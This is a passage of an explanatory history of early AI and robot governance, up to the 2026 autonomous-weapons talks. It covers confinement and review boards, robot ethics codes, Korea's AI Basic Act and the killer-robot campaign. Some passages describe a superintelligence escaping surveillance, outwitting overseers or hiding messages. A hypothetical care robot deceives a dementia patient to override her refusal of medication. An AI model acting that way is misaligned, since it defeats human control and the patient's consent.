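Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, called machine ethics "a wrong approach" in the title of a 2011 paper. He and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, expanded it into *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014), which first appeared in 2012. They complained that most papers in the field were only arguments about which human school of ethics to program into a machine. They thought this work dealt with machines at or below human level, and that rules would not restrain a much more intelligent machine, because it could find ways around them.

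They also rejected the "Moral Turing Test", in which a machine passes if it answers moral questions as a person would. Their reason was the one Muehlhauser gave Hibbard, that a machine can know what people value without pursuing it. They wanted a machine that was stable and safe, preferably with a mathematical proof, rather than one that weighed right and wrong and reached uncertain conclusions, like Moor's full ethical agent.

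The economist Robin Hanson had argued that even without shared values, people mainly need robots to obey the same laws as they do, so that everyone can trade peacefully. Yampolskiy and Fox accepted this for machines near human level, but argued that it fails for a machine that can escape surveillance, can resist punishment and has nothing to gain from trading with people. The same objection applies to every liability scheme, because a court can deter only someone it can punish.

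Yampolskiy and Fox's criticism is fair as a warning about superintelligence, but harsh toward researchers who were trying to make a medication robot behave well. They also acknowledged that their own alternative, requiring an AI that redesigns itself to prove that each new version is safe, is difficult. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that its own proofs are sound. An AI that reasons within such a system may therefore be unable to justify trusting a successor that reasons the same way.

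Yampolskiy and Fox thought it might help to confine an AI and ask it only "safe questions". Suppose a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, equally promising and each needing three years of work, and the AI says which to try first. If only one cure works, a good answer means having it after three years instead of six. The scientist invented both cures, so neither can be a trick by the AI, and an answer this short leaves almost no room for a hidden message. Trained experts would check each question beforehand. Yampolskiy and Fox called this a stopgap because a sufficiently intelligent machine might outwit the experts too.

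### Review boards for AGI research

Yampolskiy and Fox also wanted experts to review AGI research before it began. American universities have used institutional review boards since the 1970s to check research on human subjects. A researcher submits a plan, and the board can approve it, require changes or refuse it. They noted that these boards have limited formal power but have still changed how scientists run experiments.

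Yampolskiy and Fox proposed review boards on which AI experts trained in the ethics of advanced AI would examine each research proposal and decide whether it concerned narrow AI or might lead to AGI. Narrow work, such as software that sorts mail or checks spelling, could go ahead. Work that might lead to AGI would face restrictions, from supervision and limits on funding to a partial or complete ban. The boards would encourage safety research unless that research was itself too dangerous. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted this scrutiny because an AGI might destroy humanity, and because an AGI built like a human mind might be able to suffer.

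The machine ethicists who proposed the boards did not say who would appoint them or whether private companies would have to submit proposals. Medical boards have influence because universities want government grants and drug companies need permission to sell their products. In 2012, an AI company with private investors needed neither grants nor permission. It would also hesitate to show its plans to outside experts who might work for a competitor, and a military laboratory might not submit its plans at all. One critic asked who would make sure the boards were trustworthy, and whether restrictions would just let somebody else build AGI first.

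Yampolskiy and Fox pointed out that biologists had largely followed the Asilomar guidelines despite the temptation to get ahead by breaking them. But the US government soon made similar rules a condition of its research grants, which most of the scientists depended on.

Deciding what is dangerous is even harder. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and tested it mainly on translation. A board using this scheme would probably have classified the work as narrow AI and approved it. Developers first train these models to predict the next word in a sentence, which also looks much closer to spellchecking than to building a mind. If the board restricted everything that might contribute to AGI, it would have to restrict most machine learning research.

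The medical model has another gap, because under American rules, review boards weigh the risks to participants but not the possible long-range effects of using the knowledge a study produces. Yampolskiy and Fox were worried about those effects, so they needed a new kind of board with a much wider remit than a medical one.

### Review of frontier AI in 2026

China has come closest to adopting their proposal. Trial rules in force since December 2023 require companies as well as universities to set up ethics committees if they do sensitive AI research. Some projects, such as highly autonomous decision systems for uses that could endanger health or safety, need a second review by outside experts. The rules do not require anyone to assess whether a project might lead to AGI.

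Stanford University has tried a milder version. Since 2020, researchers applying for certain AI grants there have had to describe how their work might harm society and discuss it with a panel before they receive the money. The review covers the long-range effects that medical boards leave out, but it applies only to researchers seeking those grants.

Companies that build the most advanced AI mostly review their own work. They test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and decide what safeguards to add before release. The British government's AI Security Institute also tests some models in advance, by agreement with the companies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the EU's AI Act imposes the duties described earlier. Neither law requires companies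 to get an independent ethics board's permission before starting a research project.

| | Medical review board | Yampolskiy and Fox's board | Typical review of frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers examine | A research plan | A research plan | A trained model and its safeguards |
| When | Before the study | Before the research | During development and before release |
| Main concern | Harm to participants | Human extinction | Dangerous abilities and loss of control |
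| Who can refuse | The board | Unspecified; presumably the board | Usually the company |

Testing a finished model avoids part of the problem that defeats the 2012 proposal, because evaluators can measure what the model does instead of guessing where a research idea will lead. But by then the dangerous system may already exist, and the company will have paid to build it. The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could see the work earlier, but because the arrangement is voluntary, they would still depend on the companies for access.

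## What did the first robot ethics codes require?

Between 2004 and 2011, roboticists and officials in Japan, South Korea and Europe wrote codes for robots that companies already sold or hoped to sell soon, such as cleaners, toys and helpers for the elderly. The codes were soft law, like Foresight's rules for nanotechnology, and were milder than Yampolskiy and Fox's proposal for boards that could refuse dangerous research. *Toward the Human-Robot Co-Existence Society* (Weng, Chen and Sun, 2009) described officials who believed that robots would be living alongside people by 2030 and wanted to prepare.

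### A declaration and a road map

Participants at a robot fair in Fukuoka, in southern Japan, issued the World Robot Declaration on February 25, 2004. Veruggio's *Roboethics Roadmap* (2006) reproduces its three expectations, which are forecasts and not rules that a company could violate. Next-generation robots would be partners that live alongside people, would help them physically and psychologically, and would contribute to a safe and peaceful society.

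They also suited the region's business plans. Local governments had set up a council to promote the robot industry and obtained a special zone for testing walking robots on public roads. In its founding prospectus, the Kitakyushu Robot Forum, a local industry group, said it expected the robot market to reach about 3 trillion yen by 2010.

Gianmarco Veruggio, the Italian roboticist who coined the word "roboethics" in 2002, wanted something more systematic. EURON, a European network of robotics researchers, funded a workshop in Genoa in early 2006, and more than 50 people contributed to the road map that Veruggio released that July. Every page carried the words "restricted circulation", but his conference paper, *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, presented the results publicly.

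People often list the road map among the robot ethics codes, but Veruggio denied that it was one. He wrote that the workshop was not an official committee with the authority to declare principles. The contributors instead went through the main types of robot, from factory arms to robot soldiers, and listed benefits, problems and recommendations for each. They were most specific about humanoid robots. They wanted the committees that write technical standards to study rules on five subjects:

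- **Safety:** operators should be able to limit a robot's autonomy when nobody can guarantee that it will behave correctly.
- **Security:** hardware and software keys should prevent illegal use.
- **Traceability:** a recorder like an aircraft's black box should document what the robot does.
- **Identification:** each robot should have a serial number, as cars do.
- **Privacy:** the robot should encrypt sensitive data.

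Much of the other advice was thin. For medical robots, they recommended only a joint committee with bioethicists and "high security and reliability".

The safety recommendation in effect covered every robot that learns. The contributors expected such robots to behave in ways their designers could not predict. Nobody could then guarantee how any of them would behave, so operators would need a way to restrain them all. Restraint is practical for a robot that cleans floors, but much harder for a machine that can outwit its operators.

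The road map barely discussed such a machine. Its introduction predicted that humanity would live with its first "alien intelligence" in this century, and a later passage mentioned the view that robots would become a new species, morally better than us. But Veruggio limited the discussion to the next ten years and considered it premature to examine consciousness or free will in robots. This limit was reasonable for a network of engineers, but it excluded most of what worried the AI-risk organizations.

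### South Korea's unfinished charter

In March 2007, South Korea's Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy announced that it was drafting a Robot Ethics Charter. The New York Sun's *S. Korea Mulls Ethics Code For Robots* described it as possibly the first government-backed code of its kind. According to TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007), the ministry promised to finish the charter that year and to include ethical standards for users and for rebuilding and destroying robots. The Kurzweil Library's *Robot Code of Ethics to Prevent Android Abuse, Protect Humans* (2007) listed other planned contents, including ethical standards to program into robots and ways to trace each machine.

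Reporters expected the charter to follow the three laws that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his stories. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey people unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the first two.

BBC News (2007) reported that a team of five, including futurists and a science fiction writer, was writing the charter, but Reuters described a task force of 12 scientists, doctors and psychologists. The drafters wanted to protect robots from abuse as well as people from harm. Jong-Hwan Kim, a leading South Korean roboticist, told The Independent that robots would have motivation and emotion, so people should treat them like pets.

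Some press coverage made the draft sound like legislation. The Future of Things' *South Korea Drafting Robotic Laws* (2007), for example, was about an ethics charter. South Korea did pass a robot law in March 2008, the Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act, but its main purpose was to promote the industry. The Act allows but does not require the government to issue an ethics charter, which it defines as a code of conduct for people who develop, make and use robots. There is little sign that the government ever formally issued one.

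In *Model behaviour*, Veruggio welcomed the Korean plan but expected it to take a long time, because a charter should contain answers and people in roboethics were still working out the questions.

### Japan's safety guidelines

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) avoided most of those questions by treating robots as a product safety problem. The Japan Times' *Robots will have to comply with safety guidelines* (2006) reported that manufacturers would have to fit enough sensors to keep robots from running into people, use soft and light materials, and install emergency shut-off buttons. Softpedia (2006) reported that METI would also consider an independent testing body and insurance for accidents.

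Live Science's *Asimov's First Law* presented the plan as a first attempt to make Asimov's rule against harming people official. The plan only slightly resembles that rule, because Asimov's robot has to recognize harm and decide how to avoid it, while a robot with a shut-off button only has to stop when somebody presses it.

METI's 2007 draft defined risk as a combination of how often a danger occurs and how serious it is, as *Japan drafts rules for advanced robots* (2007) reported. If engineers multiply the two and count a broken hip as a thousand times worse than a bruise, a robot that bruises someone every 100 hours is as risky as one that breaks someone's hip every 100,000 hours. Engineers can get such figures for a cleaning robot by testing it, but testing can't show how often a superintelligence would escape human control.

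The draft also called for a panel of industrialists, academics, officials and lawyers to write stricter rules. METI issued the final guidelines that July, but they were not legally binding. Further progress was slow. Cabinet Office slides show a government study group still discussing safety rules from September 2008. By 2011 the state was funding research on how to verify the safety of service robots, which NEDO's interim review (2011) assessed for the government's technology agency. In 2014 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, which gave manufacturers a test they could pass or fail.

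### Rules for roboticists

British experts drafted the most influential of these codes. In September 2010, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council invited experts to a retreat on robot ethics. Edwards (2010), a legal scholar who took part, wrote in *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists* that there were about 18 participants, from fields including robotics, psychology, performance and law. In May 2011, Winfield (2011), a roboticist who also took part, announced the published draft as "not laws for robots, but guiding principles for roboticists".

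The text appeared online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, prepared it for formal publication, with only minor corrections. Its five rules amount to this:

1. Nobody should design a robot only or mainly to kill or hurt people, except for national security.
2. Humans are responsible for what robots do, and should design and operate them to comply with existing law, including the law on privacy, as far as is practicable.
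3. Robots are products, so designers should make them safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured things. Designers should not use an illusion of feelings or intentions to exploit vulnerable people, and users should be able to tell that a robot is a machine.
5. People should be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

Boden and colleagues thought Asimov's laws could not work in practice. A robot cannot know every way in which a person might come to harm, and even people get confused about what an order means. Asimov's own stories show many loopholes in the laws. Their main objection was that the laws tell robots how to behave as if they were people. Real laws should apply to the humans who design, sell and use robots, because they can take responsibility.

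Because they considered a robot a product, the drafters wanted robots to pass safety tests before going on sale, similar to those Britain already had for toys and household appliances. They also deleted a phrase that would have let owners build "self-defence" into a robot, such as a taser to deter thieves. Asimov's third law requires a robot to protect itself, but the drafters thought a robot should never carry a weapon for that purpose, which was stricter than existing law.

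The fifth rule was modelled on car registration. Britain registers who is responsible for each car but not who owns each cat, and the drafters thought robots were more like cars. A searchable online license could name a robot's manufacturer and owner, so an injured person would know whom to contact first. People could still share the blame, for example if an owner's modifications made a design fault worse.

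### A robot that pretends to be sad

Suppose a company sells a care robot to a woman with dementia. One morning she refuses to take a pill, and the robot tells her that it will be sad all day if she doesn't. She believes this and swallows the pill.

Under Asimov's laws, the robot has to decide whether it did wrong. Missing the pill might harm her, so the first law forbids the robot to do nothing. If hurting her feelings or deceiving her also counts as harm, the robot must compare the two harms. An earlier order never to lie to her would not change this, because the first law overrides the second. A robot that considered the pill more important would therefore have to lie. Asimov recognized this difficulty in his story "Liar!", in which a mind-reading robot tells people whatever they want to hear because it counts hurt feelings as harm. The robot breaks down when the truth and a lie would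 both hurt.

The EPSRC principles shift attention to the company. The woman is vulnerable and the robot's sadness is an illusion, so whether the company broke the fourth rule depends on whether it exploited her. If the robot had used the same line to sell her a more expensive subscription, that would clearly have been exploitation. Boden and colleagues gave nearly the same example, a toy whose supposed needs cost the family money. The company could argue that persuading her to take a medicine she needs is not exploitation. But the commentary on the second rule mentions a patient's right to refuse treatment, and the robot used the line to get around her refusal.

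The code called for users to be able to "lift the curtain" and see what a robot really is. That may not help a user with memory loss, who might learn that the robot has no feelings and forget it within an hour. A relative could check on the user's behalf and, under the fifth rule, find out whom to complain to.

The principles raise a more useful question than Asimov's laws do, because a company can change its product but a fictional law can't force it to. However, they don't settle the case or specify who could. They also rest on the assumption that the robot isn't really sad. If Kim was right that robots would have emotions, the robot might one day be telling the truth, and treating it purely as a product would be harder to defend.

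### Codes without penalties

None of these codes was enforced by inspectors, courts or fines. Boden and colleagues wrote that their rules were not "hard-and-fast laws" and should inform debate. EPSRC funds much of Britain's robotics research and could have made the rules a condition of its grants, as the American government had done with rules for genetic experiments. But that would not have covered companies that funded their own work.

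The drafters relied mainly on reputation to get companies to follow the rules. In one of the seven messages they published with the rules, they warned that bad practice hurts everyone in the field. They feared ending up like scientists who worked on genetically modified crops, whom they thought the press no longer took seriously. But a shared reputation gives an individual company little reason to comply. If a manufacturer sells a toy that begs children for new outfits, it keeps the profit but shares the bad publicity with the whole industry, including competitors that sell fewer outfits because they follow the fourth rule.

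In the second rule, Boden and colleagues also promised more than the law could guarantee. They wrote that if a robot's actions break the law, one or more humans will always be responsible. But in Karnow's air traffic example, a court might have found nobody liable for the crash. A register would show the families whom to ask first, but it would not require anyone to compensate them.

The five rules do not mention AGI, and they left little room for it by calling every robot a tool. Treating even very capable machines as tools is sensible for assigning responsibility, because it stops a company from blaming the robot. But the description is wrong for a machine that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Naming a responsible person is useful only if that person can still control the machine, or is at least alive to be held accountable.

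### What became of the British principles

Britain's main society for AI research held a workshop on the principles in April 2016. The University of Oxford's *Principles of Robotics*, an account of the meeting, argued that because the field moves so fast, keeping a code open to debate may be more important than getting it right. That approach is less useful to manufacturers than to philosophers, because manufacturers have to decide what to build.

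Szollosy (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, wrote that the principles had failed to last because the drafters began with an inadequate idea of what it means to be human. Joanna Bryson, one of the drafters, responded to a different kind of misunderstanding in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2017), arguing that readers should consider what the drafters intended and the setting in which they wrote.

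Szollosy's verdict is a little harsh. BS 8611, a 2016 British standard, incorporated the principles into a guide to the ethical design of robots. Like the principles, the standard was voluntary, but a buyer can write it into a contract. Daniel Dewey, the former FHI researcher who had commented on Scherer's plan, co-wrote a 2015 paper on research priorities for beneficial AI that also cited the principles.

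More recent proposals address software changes after the sale, which the product model handled badly. IIIA-CSIC's *A Road Map for Responsible Robotics* covers a robot's whole life, including independent checks before deployment and clear responsibility for later updates. The industry also still issues declarations. In its *Barcelona Declaration on Robotics and Automation* (2026), the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) asked governments for "lean and proportionate" regulation, international standards, and money to help companies grow.

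### South Korea's statute

South Korea eventually passed a law with penalties, though it covers AI in general and did not develop directly from the robot charter. Parliament approved it in December 2024 with the agreement of the ruling and opposition parties. Its full title includes the aims of developing AI and laying a foundation for trust, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). The law took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, reported that only the European Union had fully implemented such a law earlier.

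Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the law's duties into three tracks: transparency for generative and "high-impact" AI, safety for the most advanced models, and broader governance. High-impact AI is AI that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights, for example in medical devices. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall under both the safety rules and the high-impact rules. A company selling the care robot in Seoul today would have to tell the woman in advance if the robot used generative AI, which is close to what the fourth British rule required.

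Unlike the robot codes, the Act addresses the most capable models separately. It identifies them partly by the computing power used to train them, and the government set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI* contrasted this with the EU's attention to how people use AI, but the EU also has a compute threshold, set at 10^25 operations.

The fines are small. A company that fails to label AI-generated content properly may have to pay up to 30 million won, about $20,400. Kakao, a South Korean internet company that took in almost 8 trillion won in 2024, takes in that much about every two minutes. The government's powers to inspect companies and order them to correct violations, which no robot ethics code had given anyone, may matter more. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists fines for companies that refuse an inspection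 or disobey such an order.

The government intends to use these powers rarely for now. It has promised a grace period of at least one year, and according to Chambers' *Recent regulatory trends in AI industry*, investigations and fines are likely during that time only in exceptional circumstances. The Ministry of Science and ICT also planned to start a task force in February 2026 to consider changes to the Act.

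Non-binding guidance continues alongside the statute. In August 2026 the ministry was still drafting AI ethics principles, and planned to follow them with checklists for companies and teaching materials for the public (Money Today, 2026). Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads AI safety at Kakao, worried that a passage in the principles on disclosing training data would influence legislators, who had not yet settled that question.

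## How did autonomous weapons reach the diplomatic agenda by 2013?

The British robot principles prohibited designing robots to kill, except for national security. A few academics wanted a treaty to deal with that exception because they were worried about autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. They founded a committee in September 2009, and in November 2013 governments agreed to hold official talks on these weapons. No other proposal for governing AI in this period led to talks between governments.

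A weapon is autonomous because of how it chooses targets, whatever it looks like. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a pilot may make every decision for a remotely flown drone, and some autonomous weapons use no AI. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where.

### Sharkey's warnings

Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, wrote in the *Guardian* in August 2007 that people were about to hand decisions over life and death to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid" (quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *Robot wars are a reality*, 2007). He wanted international legislation before a robot arms race became hard to stop. He pointed out that South Korea and Israel were already deploying armed robots on their borders (*robot wars are a reality*, Almendron's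 copy of the article).

According to Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009), he sought press coverage because armies had begun to use unmanned vehicles to kill as well as to watch. He worried about machines too stupid for the job, while the AI-risk organizations worried about machines too intelligent to control and mostly kept their distance from the campaign.

The machines of the time were crude. In *Killing Made Easy*, Sharkey (2012) described three armed robots that the US Army sent to Iraq in 2007 but apparently never used in combat. One official explained that a gun had moved when it shouldn't have. American special forces joked that the Taliban would wait for the robot to roll past, tip it over and take the gun.

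People steered these robots by remote control, but Sharkey expected the operators to be phased out. The Pentagon wanted one soldier to direct many robots, but nobody can steer several at once. The US Air Force planned to move people from "in the loop", where they approve each attack, to "on the loop", where they watch and can intervene. Sharkey feared that machines would next find and attack targets with no human involved.

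In early 2008 Sharkey proposed a global ban on autonomous weapons until they could obey the laws of war, according to Scientific American's *Robotics Prof Sees Threat in Military Robots*. He also warned that terrorists would find such weapons easy to make. Dennis Gormley, a missile specialist, replied that Air Force officials tend to resist technology that might make their pilots obsolete, and he thought that converting a kit airplane into a flying bomb was beyond any terrorist group. Sharkey was closer to the truth about terrorists, since within ten years Islamic State was dropping explosives from small commercial drones.

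### From a committee to official talks

In *The grim reality of robots at war*, Sharkey (2008) repeated his call for international discussion and legislation, but he had no organization supporting him. In September 2009 he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. Mark Gubrud, who had written about AI and arms races in 1997, joined them later.

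When ICRAC began, its founders wanted governments to discuss banning armed autonomous systems, nuclear-armed robots and robot weapons in space, and limiting remotely controlled weapons. At a workshop in Berlin in September 2010, a majority of the participants adopted a statement that machines must not decide on the use of force. They wanted at least one person to be accountable for every decision to use force.

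This got little response from governments. In December 2012, Sharkey was still complaining that there was no international discussion, according to Robots and Avatars' *‘America’s mindless killer robots must be stopped’ by Noel Sharkey* (2012). Then the issue moved quickly:

- **November 19, 2012:** Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*. They asked governments to ban fully autonomous weapons by treaty and in national law, before anyone had built them.
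- **November 21, 2012:** The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons.
- **April 23, 2013:** A coalition of non-governmental organizations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. ICRAC was a member, and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated it.
- **May 30, 2013:** Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, presented a study of autonomous weapons to the Human Rights Council.
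- **November 15, 2013:** The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold four days of expert talks in May 2014.

Heyns asked for less than the campaign. He wanted each country to declare a moratorium on testing, producing, acquiring and using these weapons until governments had agreed on an international framework. A moratorium could lead to either a ban or rules that allowed some of the weapons. He also asked the UN to convene a panel of experts to work out what the framework should contain.

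The November 2013 decision committed governments to even less. They would hold an informal meeting to discuss "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", and the meeting could not adopt rules. Still, diplomats now had to form positions on a subject most of their governments had never considered.

### The case against the weapons

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, which Sharkey thought a robot could not do. A programmer can instruct a robot not to shoot civilians, but the robot also needs a definition of a civilian. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines civilians as people who are not combatants, and counts anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian. A robot with cameras and heat sensors might detect a person, but it would not recognize that somebody had forced a child to carry an empty rifle,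 or that insurgents had gathered to bury their dead.

Some invented figures show why this is so hard in a war against insurgents. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, of whom 20 are fighters, and a robot classifies 95 percent of each group correctly. It will recognize 19 fighters but also mistake 49 of the 980 civilians for fighters. If it kills everyone it identifies as a fighter, 72 percent of the dead will be civilians. A soldier with the same error rate would do equally badly, so Sharkey's objection depends on people being much better than machines at telling fighters from civilians.

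Part of that objection is now out of date. *Scientific American* observed in 2008 that computers could not pick a cow out of a barnyard scene, but ordinary software now does this easily. Judging a person's intentions is harder, and armed groups can learn which signs the software looks for and avoid showing them.

An attack on a lawful target must also be proportionate, meaning the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Destroying a bridge when this will probably kill five civilians might be lawful if an enemy column is about to cross, but unlawful if the column has already surrendered. The weapon can count the people on the bridge, but the military value of destroying it depends on the rest of the war. A commander could estimate that value before launch, but the estimate becomes less reliable the longer the weapon searches on its own.

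In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) argued that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that nobody can be when an autonomous weapon kills. Its programmers may not have been able to predict what it would learn to do, the commander who sent it did not choose the target, and the machine itself cannot meaningfully be punished. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be unethical.

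A government could answer that the commander accepts responsibility by launching the weapon, much as he does when he fires artillery that may miss. This works fairly well if he knows roughly what the weapon will do. Otherwise, convicting him would punish him for bad luck, unless launching such an unpredictable weapon was already a crime. Karnow's hypothetical air traffic system raised the same difficulty, but the families in that case wanted compensation, which an insurance fund could provide, whereas a war crime requires a person who can be tried.

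The argument from dignity is that a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it makes no mistakes. It cannot understand what a life is worth or choose to show mercy, so it treats its victim as an object. Some soldiers strongly agreed. Sharkey quoted Lee Fetterman, an American colonel who valued the robot he had used to search caves in Afghanistan but thought "men should decide to kill other men, not machines".

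A skeptic can reply that artillery shells and land mines don't consider the worth of their victims either. A civilian might also prefer a machine with a 1 percent chance of killing her by mistake to a soldier with a 3 percent chance. Someone who accepts the argument from dignity has to say that how people are killed can matter more than how many die, or that permitting machines to kill would lead to more deaths later.

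Better technology weakens Sharkey's objection that robots can't tell civilians from combatants, since a sufficiently good machine could pass his test. It makes Sparrow's problem worse, because it is harder for makers to answer for a machine that learns and judges more for itself. It does not affect the argument from dignity. Sharkey's 2008 proposal would have allowed the weapons to return once they could obey the law, but the campaign wanted a permanent ban, which can't be justified only by evidence that current robots are bad at recognizing civilians.

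### Could robots obey the law better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought they eventually could. This view was already part of the debate in February 2008, when CounterVortex's *Scientists want moratorium in "robot race"* reported both Sharkey's warning and another expert's claim that robot soldiers might be more ethical than human ones.

Arkin pointed out that soldiers commit war crimes out of fear, anger, exhaustion or a desire for revenge. A robot would have none of these feelings. It would not need to protect itself, so it could wait until someone fired before deciding that he was an enemy. It could also record what human soldiers did and report their crimes. Arkin cited an American military survey from the Iraq war in which fewer than half of the soldiers and Marines agreed that all noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and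 about a tenth admitted to mistreating them.

With funding from the US Army, he designed an "ethical governor", a part of the robot's software that would check each proposed attack against the laws of war and block any that broke them. If the robot detected a tank beside a hospital, the governor would block the attack, or choose a smaller weapon or a different angle that kept the expected damage within permitted limits. However, the governor can only apply the law to information from the rest of the system, so it would approve an attack on an ambulance that the sensors had misidentified as a troop carrier.

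The campaign answered that feelings can restrain soldiers as well as provoke them. Human Rights Watch argued that compassion can stop a soldier from killing, and that a dictator could order robots to fire on a crowd when his own troops might refuse. Sharkey's history of warfare offers some support for this, citing a US Army historian who claimed that only 15 to 20 percent of American riflemen in the Second World War were willing or able to fire at the enemy. Critics have severely attacked the historian's methods, but Sharkey thought other studies of battles supported the general finding that many soldiers are reluctant to kill.

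Arkin's opponents could also reject his comparison, because a robot can help a soldier without replacing him. The same sensors could warn a human operator that a target looked like an ambulance, and the same governor could block unlawful orders while a person still had to approve every lawful one. Arkin's case for full autonomy is therefore strongest when there is no time to ask anyone or when jamming has cut the radio link.

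In 2013 he supported a moratorium until robots could meet the legal standard, a position close to Heyns's. He opposed a permanent ban because he thought better machines might save civilian lives. Nobody had the evidence to settle this, since it required comparing real soldiers with a robot that did not exist.

### What counts as human control?

Article 36, a small British disarmament group in the campaign, asked governments in 2013 to require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The person in control must understand the target and its surroundings, know how the weapon is likely to behave there, and have enough time to think and intervene. Pressing a button whenever a light comes on is not enough. The weapon must also be predictable, and someone must be accountable for using it.

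An operator "on the loop" might fail this test. If she supervises 20 drones and each proposes a target once a minute, she has an average of three seconds to look at each target and decide whether to stop the attack, which would rarely be enough time to use her veto well.

Directive 3000.09 has a looser standard. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target, then launching a weapon that finds and attacks the targets itself.

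| | Directive 3000.09 (2012) | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | An "appropriate" level of judgment, which can vary with the weapon | Informed control over each attack |
| Weapons that choose human targets themselves | Senior officials can approve them | Not allowed without that control |
| Who decides whether a weapon complies | The Defense Department | Each government, under a shared international rule |
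| Who must obey | The department's own staff and forces | Every country that joined the treaty |

The directive let the department develop certain weapons through its ordinary process, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, provided they did not select people as targets. Most other autonomous weapons that could kill needed approval from three of the department's most senior officials before development, and again before the armed forces could use them. The directive also required realistic tests. But the department could waive the senior review for an urgent military need, and it could change the policy at any time. A revision in 2023 kept the phrase about appropriate judgment.

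The campaigners' phrase has a weakness too, because governments that disagree about how much control is enough can all support "meaningful" control. That vagueness made it easier to start talks, but a treaty would have to specify how long a weapon may search, over how large an area and for what kinds of target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was still using the phrase in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), its appeal to governments that November.

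### Why governments agreed to talk

The campaigners already had a forum in the CCW, a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its members met every year and could cover a new type of weapon by adding a protocol, as they had done in 1995 when they banned lasers designed to blind people. That ban came before armies had put the lasers into general use, so campaigners could cite it when diplomats said it was too early to prohibit a weapon that did not exist.

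They also had experienced help from Human Rights Watch, which had helped found the campaign that led to the 1997 landmine treaty and had worked on the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Its staff knew the diplomats and the procedures. The dates suggest that this mattered a great deal. ICRAC spent three years producing good arguments without obtaining any talks, but governments agreed to hold them within a year of *Losing Humanity*. Between its publication and that agreement, Heyns's position gave the subject an official hearing.

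A weapon is also a fairly concrete thing to ban, and the phrase "killer robots" made the harm easy to picture. The phrase was less useful to lawyers because it could also cover guns that warships already carried, which could detect and shoot down missiles automatically. Campaigners had to explain why they did not want to ban those guns. This was manageable in 2013, when governments only had to agree that the subject deserved discussion.

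The new campaign also simplified the demand to a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It dropped the remotely controlled drones and the nuclear and space weapons that ICRAC's founders had included in their list. Leaving out drones was probably wise, since the United States was using them heavily and would have defended them, whereas few armies would admit to wanting a weapon that chose its own human targets.

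The four days of informal talks also did not require any government to change its weapons program, so even countries that opposed a ban could agree to them. This makes the early success look less impressive, but the AI-risk organizations had no equivalent meeting to attend.

### The talks since 2014

No binding treaty specifically on autonomous weapons exists. The laws of war still apply to them, as they do to any weapon.

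A formal group of government experts replaced the informal talks and first met in 2017. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A year later it adopted another by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States voted for both. With these resolutions the Assembly kept the issue under discussion and requested reports and consultations, but it did not ban anything.

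António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and the president of the ICRC had asked governments to agree on a treaty by 2026. On October 29 of that year, 163 countries voted for a resolution calling for negotiations and nine abstained, including China, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The five countries that voted against it were the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). Both outlets reported that the General Assembly held the vote, but the ICRC said it took place in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament.

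The CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from November 16, had the authority to decide on a treaty. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favor of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 members could block the plan.

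Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the text became weaker during the last two days:

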